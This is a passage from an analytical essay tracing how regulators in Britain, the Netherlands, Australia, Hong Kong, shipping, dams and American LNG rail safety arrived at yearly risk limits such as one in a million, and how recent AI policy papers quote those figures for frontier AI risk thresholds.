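The American cancer figure came from tests for drug residues in meat, and the FDA settled it years before HSE published limits for accidents. The regulators who chose figures for chemical plants, dams and ships had much more contact with each other. Most had seen earlier criteria, and several worked with the same consultants. Some still consulted the public, tried a figure for years or chose a different one, while others published numbers identical to HSE's.

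A regulator copied its figures if they match an earlier set and it made no separate case for them. It derived them independently if it worked from its own data or argument. Many regulators did something in between, starting from existing figures and then reviewing them.

### Two Australian states

Western Australia adopted one in a million for homes in May 1987, nine months before HSE published its first nuclear document. It treated 10 in a million as too high, and HSE did not publish the two figures for new housing until 1989. Western Australia therefore can't have taken its numbers from either British document. Its officials may have heard HSE's figures earlier, because HSE had been advising councils for years before it published them. Dutch policy is another possible source, because Dutch officials had used risk figures since the early 1980s.

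Western Australia's Environmental Protection Authority consulted the public before adopting the 1987 figures and again before revising them in 1992. It listed 40 written submissions to the second consultation, including ones from HSE, the Dutch environment ministry and Singapore's pollution control department. Technica, a risk consultancy, also commented, as did local councils and ICI Australia, whose British parent had set target death rates for its own plants in the 1970s. Only four submissions came from conservation groups or private individuals.

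The authority summarised the comments by subject without naming who made them, so its paper doesn't show what HSE advised. Some wanted a single figure, while others wanted a band because risk estimates are so uncertain. Soon after hearing from HSE, the authority kept one in a million but dropped the upper figure, which took it further from the British scheme.

The New South Wales Department of Planning published its figures in 1990. In its guideline, the department cites HSE's 1988 document for the ALARP principle but declines to endorse HSE's limits. It justifies one in a million by saying that this risk is very low compared with the risks people already run. The current edition supports this with a table of British death rates from 1999, nine years after the figure was published, so those statistics can't have been the original reason for it.

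The current edition also explains public fears about hazards in almost the same words as HSE's 2001 document, including a reference to "Parliament or the Government of the day". The department evidently borrowed HSE's explanations but not its risk limits.

New South Wales and Western Australia also seem to have borrowed from each other. Both explain that the figure of one in a million is based on a resident who is exposed "24 hours a day and continuously day after day for the whole year", and that this is unrealistic. In 1992 Western Australia added limits of 10 in a million for buffer zones and 50 in a million for the boundary of an industrial site. New South Wales already used the same two numbers for open space and industrial sites. A survey that lists the states as two regimes therefore treats partly shared judgements as separate.

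### Hong Kong and its consultants

Hong Kong stored large amounts of LPG and chlorine close to very dense housing. In 1989 Technica reassessed the risks on one industrial island, Tsing Yi, for the government's Electrical and Mechanical Services Department. By 1992, people writing about Hong Kong's guidelines were citing HSE's planning criteria and its studies of the industrial area at Canvey Island, as well as Dutch environmental programmes and documents from both Australian states. Officials may not have known about all of these sources when they chose the figure.

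The maximum usually quoted for Hong Kong, one in 100,000 a year, is ten times the figure for homes in the Netherlands and the two Australian states. If officials knew of the stricter figure, they chose not to adopt it as their maximum. A shortage of land may explain this, because more homes would have exceeded a stricter limit. Hong Kong also treated its guidelines as an aid to decisions rather than rigid standards. Officials could exceed them, but only with approval from a suitably senior level of government.

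Technica wrote the Tsing Yi study and is also on Western Australia's list. The firm later became part of DNV, whose software Dutch law required for risk calculations from 2008. DNV also compiled criteria from different countries. The Federal Railroad Administration report, written by Sandia researchers, takes its figures for Hong Kong, Switzerland and British transport from one DNV report, which was written for the European Maritime Safety Agency as part of a project on how well damaged ships stay afloat.

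A consultancy can advise one regulator on its criteria and later write the survey that another regulator reads. If the survey leaves out a condition, such as whether a figure is a limit or only advice, later readers may never learn of it. But regulators in contact with the same consultancy still chose different figures. Hong Kong employed Technica and Western Australia heard from it, and their figures for homes differ by a factor of ten.

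### Ships and dams

The strongest match with HSE's general scheme is in shipping. IMO publishes guidelines on formal safety assessment, a method for weighing the risks, costs and benefits of proposed shipping rules. According to the Federal Railroad Administration report, the guidelines' example criteria compare with HSE's figures as follows.

| People at risk | IMO's example, yearly risk of death | HSE's general scheme |
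|---|---|---|
| Crew (HSE: workers) | Maximum 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Passengers | Maximum 1 in 10,000 | No separate figure |
| People ashore (HSE: the public) | Maximum 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Everyone | Negligible below 1 in 1 million | 1 in 1 million |

IMO also uses the British idea of an ALARP region between the boundaries. Britain is usually credited with proposing formal safety assessment to IMO in the early 1990s, which would explain how the figures reached IMO.

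The guidelines base their criteria on the principle that an appropriate level of risk is well below the total risk of accidents in daily life, although it may be similar to other risks that people do not choose. That principle would fit one in 20,000 or one in 50,000 just as well as one in 10,000, so the numbers themselves probably came from HSE. IMO's target for new ships is ten times stricter, but HSE had also chosen a benchmark ten times stricter for new nuclear stations.

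IMO has many member states, so even a figure its guidelines give only as an example can look like a worldwide agreement. The guidelines are better evidence that IMO found the British scheme useful than that its members separately judged a risk of one in ten thousand a year to be tolerable.

Dam engineers changed the British scheme more. ANCOLD and USACE both use HSE's figure of one in ten thousand a year for existing dams, but ANCOLD added a stricter figure for new dams and USACE dropped the broadly acceptable region. Both bodies therefore reviewed what they borrowed, though neither appears to have derived the one in ten thousand figure independently.

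### From British hospitals to American railways

In the late 2010s, American railways wanted to carry liquefied natural gas as freight and use it as fuel. The Federal Railroad Administration had to rule on some of these proposals but had no numerical limit on the risk. Sandia's survey found no criterion anywhere that applied directly to carrying natural gas by rail.

Consultants therefore borrowed the criteria for fixed gas plants in NFPA 59A, the National Fire Protection Association's standard. *ETS LLC Quantitative Risk Analysis* (2019), a study of gas trains, used the 2016 edition, which had boundaries at 10, 1 and 0.3 in a million a year. Its consultants wrote that the criteria "appear to be based on" HSE's guidance, citing a chapter on British planning criteria in a 2009 handbook from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers.

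HSE's 1989 planning advice contained the same three figures. The table traces them through two editions of the American standard to Sandia's recommendation for trains.

| Yearly risk, in a million | HSE planning advice, 1989 | NFPA 59A, 2016 | NFPA 59A, 2019 | Sandia, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | Not used | Not used | Above this, only land the operator controls or has a legal agreement for | Unacceptable above this |
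| 10 | Above this, a substantial risk for 25 or more people | No homes, offices or shops above this | Not used | Not used |
| 1 | Below this, negligible for ordinary housing | No shopping centres or restaurants above this | Not used | Not used |
| 0.3 | Level often sought where many people would be vulnerable | No schools or hospitals above this | No schools, hospitals or jails above this | Acceptable for everyone below this |

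The American standard's boundaries at 10 and 1 in a million are weak evidence of copying from HSE, because Flanders uses them too. The shared figure of 0.3 in a million is stronger evidence. Both HSE and the American standard use it for buildings such as schools and hospitals, whereas New South Wales chose 0.5 and Flanders chose 0.1. In both the British and American schemes, whether housing was acceptable at a risk between 1 and 10 in a million also depended on how many people would live there. An American committee could have reached 0.3 by itself, since it is about halfway between one in a million and one in 10 million on a logarithmic scale. But all three figures and their uses are so alike that the British planning zones are the most likely source.

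That conclusion is still an inference, because the consultants wrote "appear" and were describing someone else's standard. Minutes or drafts from the committee could show whether it is correct.

Jablonski's *NFPA 59A Perspective* listed the committee's 30 voting members by category: nine special experts, eight users of the standard, five manufacturers, five enforcers of the rules and three people from insurance. No category was for people living near gas plants. Officials and companies also dominated Western Australia's consultation, but it invited the public to comment on the figures.

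There is also some doubt about how much practical testing the method had received. NFPA (2013) published a proposal from Phani Raj, of the consultancy Technology & Management Systems, to correct the tables that analysts needed for assessing a site. He pointed out that the probabilities of pipe failure lacked proper units, which made the analysis "impossible". Few people can have used the method as printed. (The Sandia researchers later thanked a Phani Raj at the Federal Railroad Administration for reviewing their work, and he may be the same person.)

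### How the 0.3 figure changed

By 2019 the American standard had dropped the boundaries at 10 in a million and 1 in a million, which raised the permitted risk for restaurants and shopping centres fiftyfold.

The harm had also changed, because HSE's 0.3 in a million was the chance of a dangerous dose, while the 2019 standard used the same number for the chance of death. If a quarter of people who receive a dangerous dose die, HSE's figure would correspond to a risk of death of about 0.08 in a million, so the American figure would allow about four times as much risk. The 2019 edition has separate criteria for irreversible harm, which are ten times as high as those for death.

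Sandia changed the figure's purpose again. The Federal Railroad Administration report recommends treating a risk of death below 0.3 in a million a year as acceptable for everybody near a railway. The regulator could approve a proposal with a risk between 0.3 and 50 in a million only if the risk was as low as reasonably practicable and no school, hospital or other sensitive site was exposed to it. The report recommends rejecting any proposal with a risk above 50 in a million.

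The researchers extended the strictest figure to everyone because a derailment can release gas very quickly. A leak at a fixed plant may develop slowly enough for healthy adults to leave, whereas patients and prisoners are harder to move. After a derailment, there may be no time for anyone to get away, in which case people in an ordinary house are about as vulnerable as those in a hospital. This is a good argument for treating the two groups alike, but not for setting the shared level at 0.3 in a million.

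The researchers relied on comparisons with other accepted risks and on expert judgement to set the level. They acknowledged that no mathematical model can determine whether a risk is acceptable. They considered other approaches, including a cost-benefit test, which they rejected because it would require putting a price on a life. They also noted that their figures fell in the middle of those used elsewhere and resembled the schemes of HSE and IMO, which they described as well respected.

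A regulator reading the recommendation would see support from a British agency, an international organisation and an American expert committee, but much of that support came from the British agency. IMO's example figures match HSE's, and the American standard probably took its 0.3 from HSE's planning advice. According to the report's disclaimer, its recommendations do not necessarily reflect the views of the US government, so this figure should not be listed as an American legal limit.

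The borrowed figure had already affected analysts' results. *ETS LLC Quantitative Risk Analysis* did not report risks below 0.3 in a million because the gas-plant standard placed no restrictions there, so readers could not see how far those smaller risks extended. It warned that the standard ignored factors specific to transport, and it also gave results for one in a million, which it described as the commonly accepted level for sensitive groups near transport routes.

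Sandia's 0.3 therefore probably comes from Britain's planning zones. American committees and researchers kept the number but applied it to a different harm, a different group of people and a different decision. Kelly found that the purpose of the American cancer figure had changed in a similar way.

### Evidence of separate judgement

Regulators also chose not to copy some parts of schemes they knew. In 1992 Western Australia refused to set a numerical limit on societal risk, although the Dutch used such limits and the Dutch ministry had commented on Western Australia's review. The Western Australian authority said more research was needed and that it would judge each proposal on its merits.

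New South Wales adopted provisional lines for societal risk that it described as broadly consistent with those elsewhere, but it adjusted them using its own studies of plants around Port Botany and the neighbouring industrial areas. Such studies can show whether local industry is able to meet a criterion, but not whether the people nearby would accept the risk, so a regulator could use them and still have borrowed its idea of what is tolerable.

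Experience also affected whether regulators kept a figure. Western Australia dropped its looser boundary. New South Wales kept its figures in 2011 after about 20 years of use and reported that they had been widely accepted. The American gas committee changed most of its boundaries within three years. A regulator that keeps a borrowed number after years of use has still learned something about the number's practical effects.

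A citation doesn't show why a regulator chose its figure. Officials may copy a number because they trust the first regulator, because industry wants the same rule everywhere, or because a familiar figure is easier to defend. They may also choose a number for their own reasons and look for precedents afterwards. The New South Wales guideline says its reasoning is consistent with that of most authorities at home and abroad. That consistency may be why the figure was chosen, or it may be mentioned to reassure readers.

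A missing citation does not show that a regulator chose its figure independently. Western Australia's 1992 paper justifies one in a million by the authority's own experience and cites no foreign limit. But the authority had adopted the figure five years earlier, when other regulators were already using risk criteria.

### The number of separate origins

The table shows the record for each regime. "Reviewed" means the regulator knew of earlier criteria but consulted, tested or changed them before settling on its own. Some links are uncertain, so the last column gives the most likely classification.

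| Regime and date | Earlier criteria and advisers | Reason for the figure | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands, early 1980s | Separate national policy; contact with Britain | Usually described as a small share of natural mortality | Derived afresh |
| US nuclear regulator, 1983 | No foreign figure needed for the calculation | 0.1 per cent of the risk of death in accidents | Derived afresh |
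| Britain, HSE, 1988 and 1992 | Royal Society principles; radiation limits | Workers' death rates and everyday risks | Derived afresh |
| Western Australia, 1987 and 1992 | HSE, the Dutch ministry and Technica commented on the revision | Small enough to accept; workable in use | Reviewed |
| New South Wales, 1990 | HSE's 1988 document | Very low beside existing risks | Reviewed |
| Hong Kong, by 1992 | British, Dutch and Australian criteria; Technica | Not clear for the number itself | Reviewed, with a different result |
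| ANCOLD, 2003 edition | Usually traced partly to HSE | Adapted to old and new dams | Reviewed |
| USACE, 2014 | ANCOLD and HSE | Equity for the person most at risk | Reviewed |
| IMO, 2018 edition | Numbers match HSE's | Below the total accident risk in daily life | Copied as examples |
| NFPA 59A, 2016 edition | Numbers match HSE's planning advice | Not clear for the numbers themselves | Probably copied |
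| Sandia, 2020 | NFPA 59A, with comparisons to HSE and IMO | Accepted risks and expert judgement | Reviewed |

Only the first three rows describe figures that a regulator seems to have worked out for itself, and even those were not completely independent. British and Dutch officials were in close contact and could have influenced each other. But their reasons differed, and HSE used one in a million as a floor while the Dutch used it as a ceiling, which suggests that the two countries made separate judgements.

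The American nuclear figure has the clearest derivation, since it is set at 0.1 per cent of the ordinary risk of death in accidents. That percentage was a choice, but the calculation did not start from a British or Dutch limit.

Regulators prefer round numbers, so even a genuine match is less surprising. If two regulators each picked at random from one in 100,000, one in a million and one in 10 million, they would agree one time in three.

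The record suggests that Britain alone originated the figure of one in ten thousand a year as the most risk the public should tolerate. The figure of one in a million appears to have originated separately in Britain and the Netherlands, and also in the United States if the American nuclear goal, which is half that risk, counts as the same figure.

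## Is there an independent reason for one in a million?

Regulators who want their own reason for a limit usually start with a risk that people already run, such as the ordinary risk of dying, and allow a new hazard to add a small fraction of that risk. They have to choose the fraction themselves, although they can look up the existing risk. The best-known calculations of this kind give limits between one in 100 million and one in 100,000 a year.

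### The death rate of children

*Risk assessment in the Netherlands* (Beroggi, Abbas and colleagues, 1997) traces the Dutch safety goals to *Premises for Risk Management*, a 1989 annex to the national environmental plan. The usual explanation is that the government began with older children, who are less likely to die than people of any other age. Their risk of death was about one in ten thousand a year, and the government decided that a hazardous plant should add no more than 1 per cent to that risk, or one in a million a year.

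Starting from the lowest death rate protects the people whose risk a plant would raise most in proportion. The choice of starting rate also affects how large the added risk looks. HSE compared the same one in a million with an average death rate of one in a hundred, and so could describe it as an increase of 0.01 per cent.

The 1 per cent may combine two choices of a tenth. The Health Council of the Netherlands' *Principles of radiation protection* (1994) explains that Dutch environmental policy derived its limit of one in a million for each source from a limit of one in 100,000 for all radiation sources together. If all the sources together may add a tenth to a child's risk, and each source may contribute a tenth of that, each may add 1 per cent. The second choice can at least be checked, because it makes sense only if few people are exposed to more than about ten sources.

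The explanation may also have been written after the number was chosen. Dutch officials had used risk figures for LPG since the early 1980s, and if one in a million was already among them, the annex justified an existing limit.

For floods, the Dutch proposed a limit of one in 100,000 a year, which is 10 per cent of the same children's risk of death instead of 1 per cent. *Derivation of new safety standards in the Netherlands*, a textbook chapter, justifies the difference partly by calling flooding a more "natural" hazard. The flood risk in large parts of the country was already above even this looser limit.

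Railway engineers have a similar method called minimum endogenous mortality. As it is usually described, they start from a death rate of 2 in 10,000 a year for children between 5 and 15. They then assume that each person is exposed to about 20 technical systems, and allow a new system to add a twentieth of that death rate, or one in 100,000 a year.

People usually trace this method to the European standard EN 50126-1, and CENELEC's *CLC/TR 50126-2* (2007) gives engineers guidance on the standard's principles for accepting risk. But European railways can often do without a mortality figure. Van Veen's *Is it safe enough?* (2014) describes the compulsory EU method for assessing changes to a railway, under which the assessor may rely on codes of practice, compare the change with a similar system, or estimate the risk explicitly. Only the third option obviously needs a numerical limit. The EU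 method is also based on the assumption that the railway is safe before the change, so it mostly preserves the existing level of safety.

### The American nuclear goal

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) based its safety goal on the ordinary risk of dying in an accident. The goal, adopted on trial in 1983 and in final form in 1986, allows a nuclear plant to add 0.1 per cent to that risk for an average person living within a mile of the site boundary. This addition is about 5 in 10 million a year.

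A second goal applies the same 0.1 per cent to deaths from cancer. *Analysis of different quantitative safety goals for nuclear power plants* (Kim and Kim, 2018) puts the cancer death rate at 19 in 10,000 a year, so this goal comes to about 2 in a million a year.

Analysts often check simpler targets first, because calculating a neighbour's risk takes a lot of work. Suppose a reactor has a large early release of radioactivity once in 100,000 years, and the release has a 3 in 100 chance of killing a given person within a mile. That person's risk is 0.3 in a million a year, which meets the goal.

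NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, a history published in 2025, reports that the Atomic Industrial Forum, a trade body, wanted a limit of one in 100,000 a year, 20 times looser than the eventual goal. During the consultation, many industry commenters asked for 1 per cent instead of 0.1 per cent, according to Kim and Kim. The commission chose 0.1 per cent on the grounds that people living near a reactor would then have no special concern about it. It added that a larger risk would not necessarily be significant.

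General Atomic, a reactor company, supported one in a million with an argument of its own. It asked how rare an accident must be before the country could expect never to see it. Its engineers thought an accident with a frequency of one in 10,000 per reactor-year had an even chance of happening during the whole American nuclear programme, which implies a programme of about 7,000 reactor-years. Over that many reactor-years, an accident with a frequency of one in a million would have a 99 per cent chance of never happening.

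This argument is not based on mortality or foreign limits, but it concerns how often an accident happens, not anyone's risk of death. It also depends on the size of the programme. Over 70,000 reactor-years, the same accident would have about a 7 per cent chance, and the company would have needed one in 10 million to be equally confident.

### Natural hazards and natural radiation

People usually credit the comparison with natural hazards to Chauncey Starr, an American engineer, who made it in a 1969 paper. According to the NRC history, he proposed a later version in 1981, with two figures for nuclear power. The upper figure was one in ten thousand a year, roughly the risk of routine living. (TU Delft gives about the same figure for accidents at home and for young men in traffic.) The lower figure, a target for designers, was a hundredth of the minimal risk from natural hazards.

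Starr's upper figure is the top of the common band, one in ten thousand a year, and he proposed it seven years before HSE published its nuclear document. So the figure was not a purely British idea, although the NRC did not adopt it as a limit for people living near reactors.

His lower figure is less certain, because the history gives it both as one in 100 million and as 0.1 deaths per million people, which is ten times higher. The first would fit a natural risk of one in a million a year, and the second a natural risk of one in 100,000. Niehaus, of the International Atomic Energy Agency, estimates that natural catastrophes kill about one person in 100,000 a year worldwide, which supports the second. Either way, Starr's design target was well below one in a million.

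Howard Adler and Alvin Weinberg compared man-made radiation with natural radiation in 1978. Weinberg explains their reasoning in *Science and Its Limits*. People have always lived with natural radiation, and the species has survived, so it can't be very harmful. An addition small compared with the natural level should therefore be acceptable, and nobody could detect its effects.

Adler suggested using the standard deviation of natural radiation as the measure of "small". This is about 20 millirem a year, or a fifth of the average. By this measure, a nuclear plant could expose its neighbours to about as much extra radiation as they might get by moving to another part of the country.

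By HSE's estimate of the cancer risk from radiation, Adler's 20 millirem (0.2 millisieverts) adds a risk of one in 100,000 a year, ten times the bottom of the common band. The survival of the species is also a weak test, because humanity would easily survive even if natural radiation killed one person in 20,000 every year, as it could by the same estimate.

Dutch radiation policy was far stricter in the 1980s, when it treated a risk of one in 100 million a year from any one source as negligible and translated this into a dose of 0.04 millirem. Van der Schaaf and Smetsers (2020), of the Dutch public health institute, report in *Een verkenning van het begrip verwaarloosbaarheid, toegepast op straling* that the government later stopped trying to reduce exposures to that level because it was unrealistic. European law now lets regulators exempt artificial sources that give people less than 1 millirem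 a year, and natural sources that give them less than 100. Van der Schaaf and Smetsers conclude that calling a risk negligible is a judgement and that science cannot determine it.

The Dutch made a similar change for polluted soil. They had used a risk of one in 100 million to set target concentrations for cancer-causing chemicals, but some soils naturally exceeded those targets. Around 2008 they replaced the targets with the level that 95 per cent of samples from relatively clean areas would meet. This approach is close to Adler's idea, and the level it sets does not correspond to a fixed risk of death.

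### Did anyone choose the fraction to fit?

The table compares these calculations. It gives a range for natural radiation because HSE and the Dutch converted dose to risk differently.

| Starting risk | Size per year | Fraction allowed | Result per year, in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death of a Dutch child (usual explanation) | 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 1 |
| Same starting risk, Dutch flood proposal | 1 in 10,000 | 10% | 10 |
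| Death of a child, railway method (as usually described) | 2 in 10,000 | 5% | 10 |
| Fatal accident, United States | 5 in 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.5 |
| Fatal cancer, United States | 19 in 10,000 | 0.1% | 1.9 |
| Natural hazards, Starr | 1 to 10 in a million | 1% | 0.01 to 0.1 |
| Natural radiation, Adler and Weinberg | 25 to 50 in a million | 20% | 5 to 10 |

The results differ by up to a factor of 1,000. The fractions range from 0.1 to 20 per cent, and choosing a different fraction would have given one in a million in each case.

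The Americans probably did not work backwards from one in a million, because their round fraction gives results that are not round and that change with the death rate. The Dutch case is harder to judge because the starting risk, the fraction and the result are all powers of ten. The looser limit for floods suggests that the Dutch considered what was achievable and did not treat 1 per cent as a principle.

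Adler's fraction has the best claim to be based on evidence, because it reflects how much natural radiation varies. But he could have chosen half a standard deviation or two standard deviations instead. Weinberg admits that any such level is "somewhat arbitrary". He also mentions setting the level at a tenth of the lowest dose with a demonstrable effect, but says only tradition supports the tenth. His example of that tradition is the tenfold gap between the old radiation limits for workers and the public, the same ratio that HSE used.

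A limit tied to the death rate also has the odd effect of loosening as more people die. Kim and Kim note that cancer deaths are becoming more common in Korea, which uses the American 0.1 per cent rule. The permitted risk from reactors therefore rises too. By the same logic, a Dutch government that kept strictly to 1 per cent would have to tighten its limit whenever fewer children died.

### Fischhoff's objection

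Fischhoff (1994), in *Acceptable Risk*, argues that it is a mistake to search for an acceptable level of risk, because people choose between courses of action, each with benefits as well as risks. Somebody might overtake a slow car to save time, and on another night wait to drive until the drunk drivers have gone home. That person can rationally accept a different level of risk each time.

A fixed limit ignores these differences. Fischhoff imagines two people at the boundary of the same plant. One is a middle-aged employee who lives there for the cheap housing and the short walk to work. The other is a child whose parents could not afford to move when the plant arrived. A limit on individual risk gives both the same protection, although only the employee gets anything in return for the risk.

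He proposes instead that a technology is acceptable if its benefits outweigh its risks for every member of society. He therefore writes that if agencies demanded the same level of risk from very different technologies, it would be "a serious indictment of our regulatory processes".

Others have reached similar conclusions from different premises. *How safe is safe enough?*, a thesis on Dutch industrial and flood safety, judges policies by whether the winners could compensate the losers, even if they never do. Fischhoff rejects that test because it lets a few people suffer for everybody else's benefit. But the thesis also warns that looking at risks alone easily leads to wrong conclusions. *Reasonableness and Tolerability in the System of Radiological Protection*, by a task group of the International Commission on Radiological Protection, likewise finds "no universal value of individual risk"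 that separates tolerable from intolerable risks.

A regulator could reply that it needs to know what level of risk is worth investigating, and that it can decide this without weighing the benefits of each plant. Suppose 100 people live beside a plant that adds one in a million a year to each person's risk. Removing the risk would prevent one death in 10,000 years. If the regulator values preventing a death at £2 million, removing the risk is worth £200 a year, and an inspector could spend more than that just finding out whether a further precaution was worthwhile.

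This is a good independent reason for a floor, and for small groups it gives roughly the right order of magnitude. But the result depends on the number of people exposed. If the same risk affected a million people, removing it would prevent a death every year and be worth £2 million a year, which would easily justify the cost of an investigation. A floor for individual risk therefore needs some check on how many people are exposed. It also needs an exception for very cheap precautions, such as the gas safety checks that HSE enforced even though the average risk was already below one in a million.

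The National Academies' *Commentary on Representative Safety Goals and Approaches* says that activities are rarely regulated intensively if they contribute less than 0.1 per cent of the average yearly risk of death or disability. With an American death rate of about 0.9 per cent a year, that threshold is roughly 9 in a million a year for deaths alone. There are large exceptions, such as EPA's goal for cancer-causing air pollution, which is several hundred times lower.

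The reply does not help a regulator that uses one in a million as a ceiling. The Dutch decree forbade a new plant above that level near ordinary housing, even if the plant was very useful. To defend that, the government needs a reason to disregard the benefits, and the obvious one is fairness to neighbours who get none of them. Fischhoff shares that concern, but his principle, taken literally, would be stricter than the decree. Even a risk of one in 10 million outweighs the benefit to a neighbour who gets nothing from the plant, so the company would have to offer compensation.

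### What matching figures prove

Suppose ten regulators each pick a limit at random from five powers of ten, from one in 10,000 to one in 100 million. Each of the other nine has a one in five chance of matching the first, so the chance that all ten match is about one in two million (5⁹ is 1,953,125). If only two pick at random and the other eight each copy one of them, the chance rises to one in five. With three originals, roughly the number the citation record supports, it is one in 25.

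A match that unlikely would rule out luck, but it would not show that the regulators were right, because they might share a habit. Suppose each regulator has an even chance of choosing one in a million because the phrase is familiar, and otherwise picks at random from the other four. Ten independent regulators would then all match about once in a thousand trials instead of once in two million, even though none of them had learned anything about risk.

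Regulators may also start from the same statistics. Kim and Kim calculate that the American rule gives about 6 in 10 million for accidents in Korea, very close to the American result, because the two countries have similar accident death rates. A match between any two such countries would reflect their similar death rates and would not be evidence that 0.1 per cent was a sensible choice.

A regulator that examines a figure before borrowing it does add some evidence, because it might have refused. Suppose such a regulator adopts 90 per cent of sound figures and 50 per cent of unsound ones. Each adoption then multiplies the odds that the figure is sound by 1.8, and eight adoptions after independent reviews would multiply them by about 110. A regulator that copies figures without examining them adopts sound and unsound ones alike, so its adoption leaves the odds unchanged.

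Refusals then count too, and in this example each one divides the odds by five, which cancels almost three adoptions. Hong Kong probably knew of the stricter figure for homes and set its maximum ten times higher, and the US Army Corps of Engineers declined to treat any risk from its dams as broadly acceptable. Both had reasons specific to their own hazards, so neither decision is clear evidence against one in a million, but a list of the regulators that use the figure would omit them. Multiplying the odds also assumes that regulators make mistakes independently. Officials who read the same British accident statistics and hire the same consultants are likely to overlook the same problems, so eight reviews may provide little more evidence than one.

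## How have writers on AI used the band?

Of three papers on AI policy published since 2024, two quote the British nuclear figures of one in ten thousand and one in a million a year. The third uses the word "intolerable" but cites no figure from the band. All three draw on older industries' methods of limiting risk, but none proposes the band as a limit for AI.

Interest in such limits grew after a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Sixteen AI companies promised to set out the thresholds at which severe risks from their models would be "intolerable" unless the companies took adequate precautions. They could define a threshold by what a model can do, by an estimate of risk or in other ways.

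### The nuclear figures

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) discusses how such limits could work for the most capable general-purpose models. It gives the British nuclear figures as one example from another industry, describing a member of the public's risk of death as "unacceptable" above one in ten thousand "per plant-year" and "broadly acceptable" below one in a million. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) repeats the example in nearly the same words and credits the earlier paper.

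Both papers cite the 2020 safety assessment principles of ONR, Britain's nuclear regulator. The numbers match, but the unit and some of the conditions do not.

| Text | Who is at risk | Unit | Accidents included |
|---|---|---|---|
| ONR's target | A person outside the site | Per year | Those at every facility on the site |
| Koessler and colleagues | A member of the public | Per plant-year | Not stated |
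| Ziosi and colleagues | Not stated | Per plant-year | Not stated |

A reader could take "per plant-year" to mean that each reactor has its own allowance. Three reactors on one site could then expose a neighbour to a risk of three in ten thousand a year, three times what ONR's target allows. ONR has separate targets for a single facility, and it estimates that a facility that only just met them would expose a neighbour to a risk of about one in 100,000 a year. The phrase has some basis in HSE's older nuclear document, which applied its upper limit to each large plant.

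Ziosi and colleagues also leave out the words "of a member of the public", although ONR's general boundary for workers is ten times higher, at one in a thousand. The omission matters less for accidents alone, because ONR then uses one in ten thousand for people on the site too. It does so because workers get most of their risk from radiation during normal operation.

ONR applies the "unacceptable" level less strictly than the word implies. A new facility should meet the upper figure, but an old one that exceeds it may keep running if the operator shows that no further precaution is reasonably practicable in the short term, though inspectors must also consider shutting it down. ONR tells inspectors to treat the targets as approximate, since a small change to an estimate "does not make an unsafe situation safe".

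The same document also sets a target for accidents that kill 100 or more people, immediately or eventually, which is closer to what worries most writers on AI. The upper level is one in 100,000 a year for the whole site, and the level at which inspectors need not press for further improvement is one in 10 million. Both are ten times stricter than the figures for an individual. ONR counts deaths over 100 years but only in the British population. That limit would be hard to defend for AI because, as Koessler and colleagues point out, AI companies sell their services worldwide, so the harm could occur anywhere.

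The mistakes in the quotations are small, and neither paper's argument depends on them. But the figures passed from HSE to ONR and then through two AI papers, each of which left out a condition that its source had included. Neither AI paper should count as an endorsement of the figures, because both give them as an illustration and neither examines whether they are right.

### Copying among regulators

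Koessler and colleagues do not treat the agreement among regulators as independent. Based on what they call a non-systematic survey of several industries, they write that most regulators "appear to have reviewed and copied" thresholds from other industries or countries, and that this may be why many use one in a million a year. The history of the figures largely supports them, although some regulators changed the thresholds they borrowed.

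Koessler and colleagues' wording hides a difference in how regulators use the one-in-a-million figure. They define a risk threshold as a limit on how much estimated risk is acceptable, then name HSE and the International Maritime Organization (IMO) among the bodies that use one in a million as a threshold. Both bodies use it as the lower of two boundaries, but a reader who knew only this passage might think that they forbid any higher risk. The paper describes both boundaries correctly elsewhere.

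They also report that regulators agree much less about accidents with many deaths. For accidents with 1,000 deaths, they give acceptable frequencies from one in a million to one in 100 billion a year, although the first figure should be one in 10 million by the formula in the survey they cite. An AI company looking for a precedent on how often a catastrophe is acceptable would therefore find regulators divided.

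### Why the number should not decide

Koessler and colleagues want AI companies to use risk thresholds, but only to inform decisions, mainly because nobody can yet estimate the risks reliably. There have been few incidents to learn from, and researchers don't understand well how AI systems work or why they fail. The relevant knowledge is also split between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which have intelligence about who might misuse them.

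Risk is easier to estimate for a chemical plant than for AI, yet when five experienced teams estimated the risk from the same ammonia store, their results differed more than tenfold at some distances. A strict limit would also give an AI company a reason to produce a low estimate, and the uncertainty would make that estimate hard to challenge. Koessler and colleagues suggest using outside assessors, or having different people estimate each step of an attack so that no single person controls the result.

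They recommend using a risk threshold mainly to set a capability threshold, a level of ability at which a company must add safeguards. Suppose a regulator decided how much a model may add to the yearly chance of a biological attack. Analysts would estimate how many groups might attempt one, where those groups usually fail and how much help would get them past those points. From day to day, the company would rely on testing whether its model gave that much help, because this is much easier than estimating the chance of an attack.

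A company could also compare an estimate directly with the risk threshold before releasing a model. An estimate above the threshold might oblige the company to tell its board or the regulator, or to carry out more tests, but it need not stop the release automatically.

Whoever sets a risk limit must first decide which harms it covers. Koessler and colleagues give the example of American rocket launches, where the regulator used to set separate limits on the risk from debris, toxic gas and blast, each at 30 in a million. In 2016 it replaced them with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three together. The total rose only from 90 to 100 in a million, but anyone who compared 30 with 100 without knowing the scope would conclude that the rule had become three times looser. An AI limit could likewise cover one kind of attack, all the harm one model might cause, or all the harm a company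 might cause.

Koessler and colleagues are also reluctant to copy an existing number for AI. Regulators have usually set limits by looking at the risks people already accept or at limits in other industries, but AI's benefits may not resemble those of any other industry. They therefore think somebody may have to weigh AI's harms and benefits directly. Their main precedent is shipping, where regulators calculated how much benefit aviation provides for each death and applied the same ratio to ships. The regulators measured benefit by company revenue, which would miss much of the value of a scientific discovery made with AI.

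This approach partly answers Fischhoff's objection that a fixed limit ignores benefits, because a regulator would consider benefits when setting the limit, though companies could not use them later to justify exceeding it. But general-purpose models have so many uses that one limit would still have to cover activities with very different benefits.

### "Intolerable" without a probability

Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) go further in specifying what AI companies should not allow. Their paper, *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, comes from the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity at the University of California, Berkeley. It mentions aviation, medicine, nuclear power and chemical manufacturing as precedents, but finds "no one-size-fits-all approach" among them.

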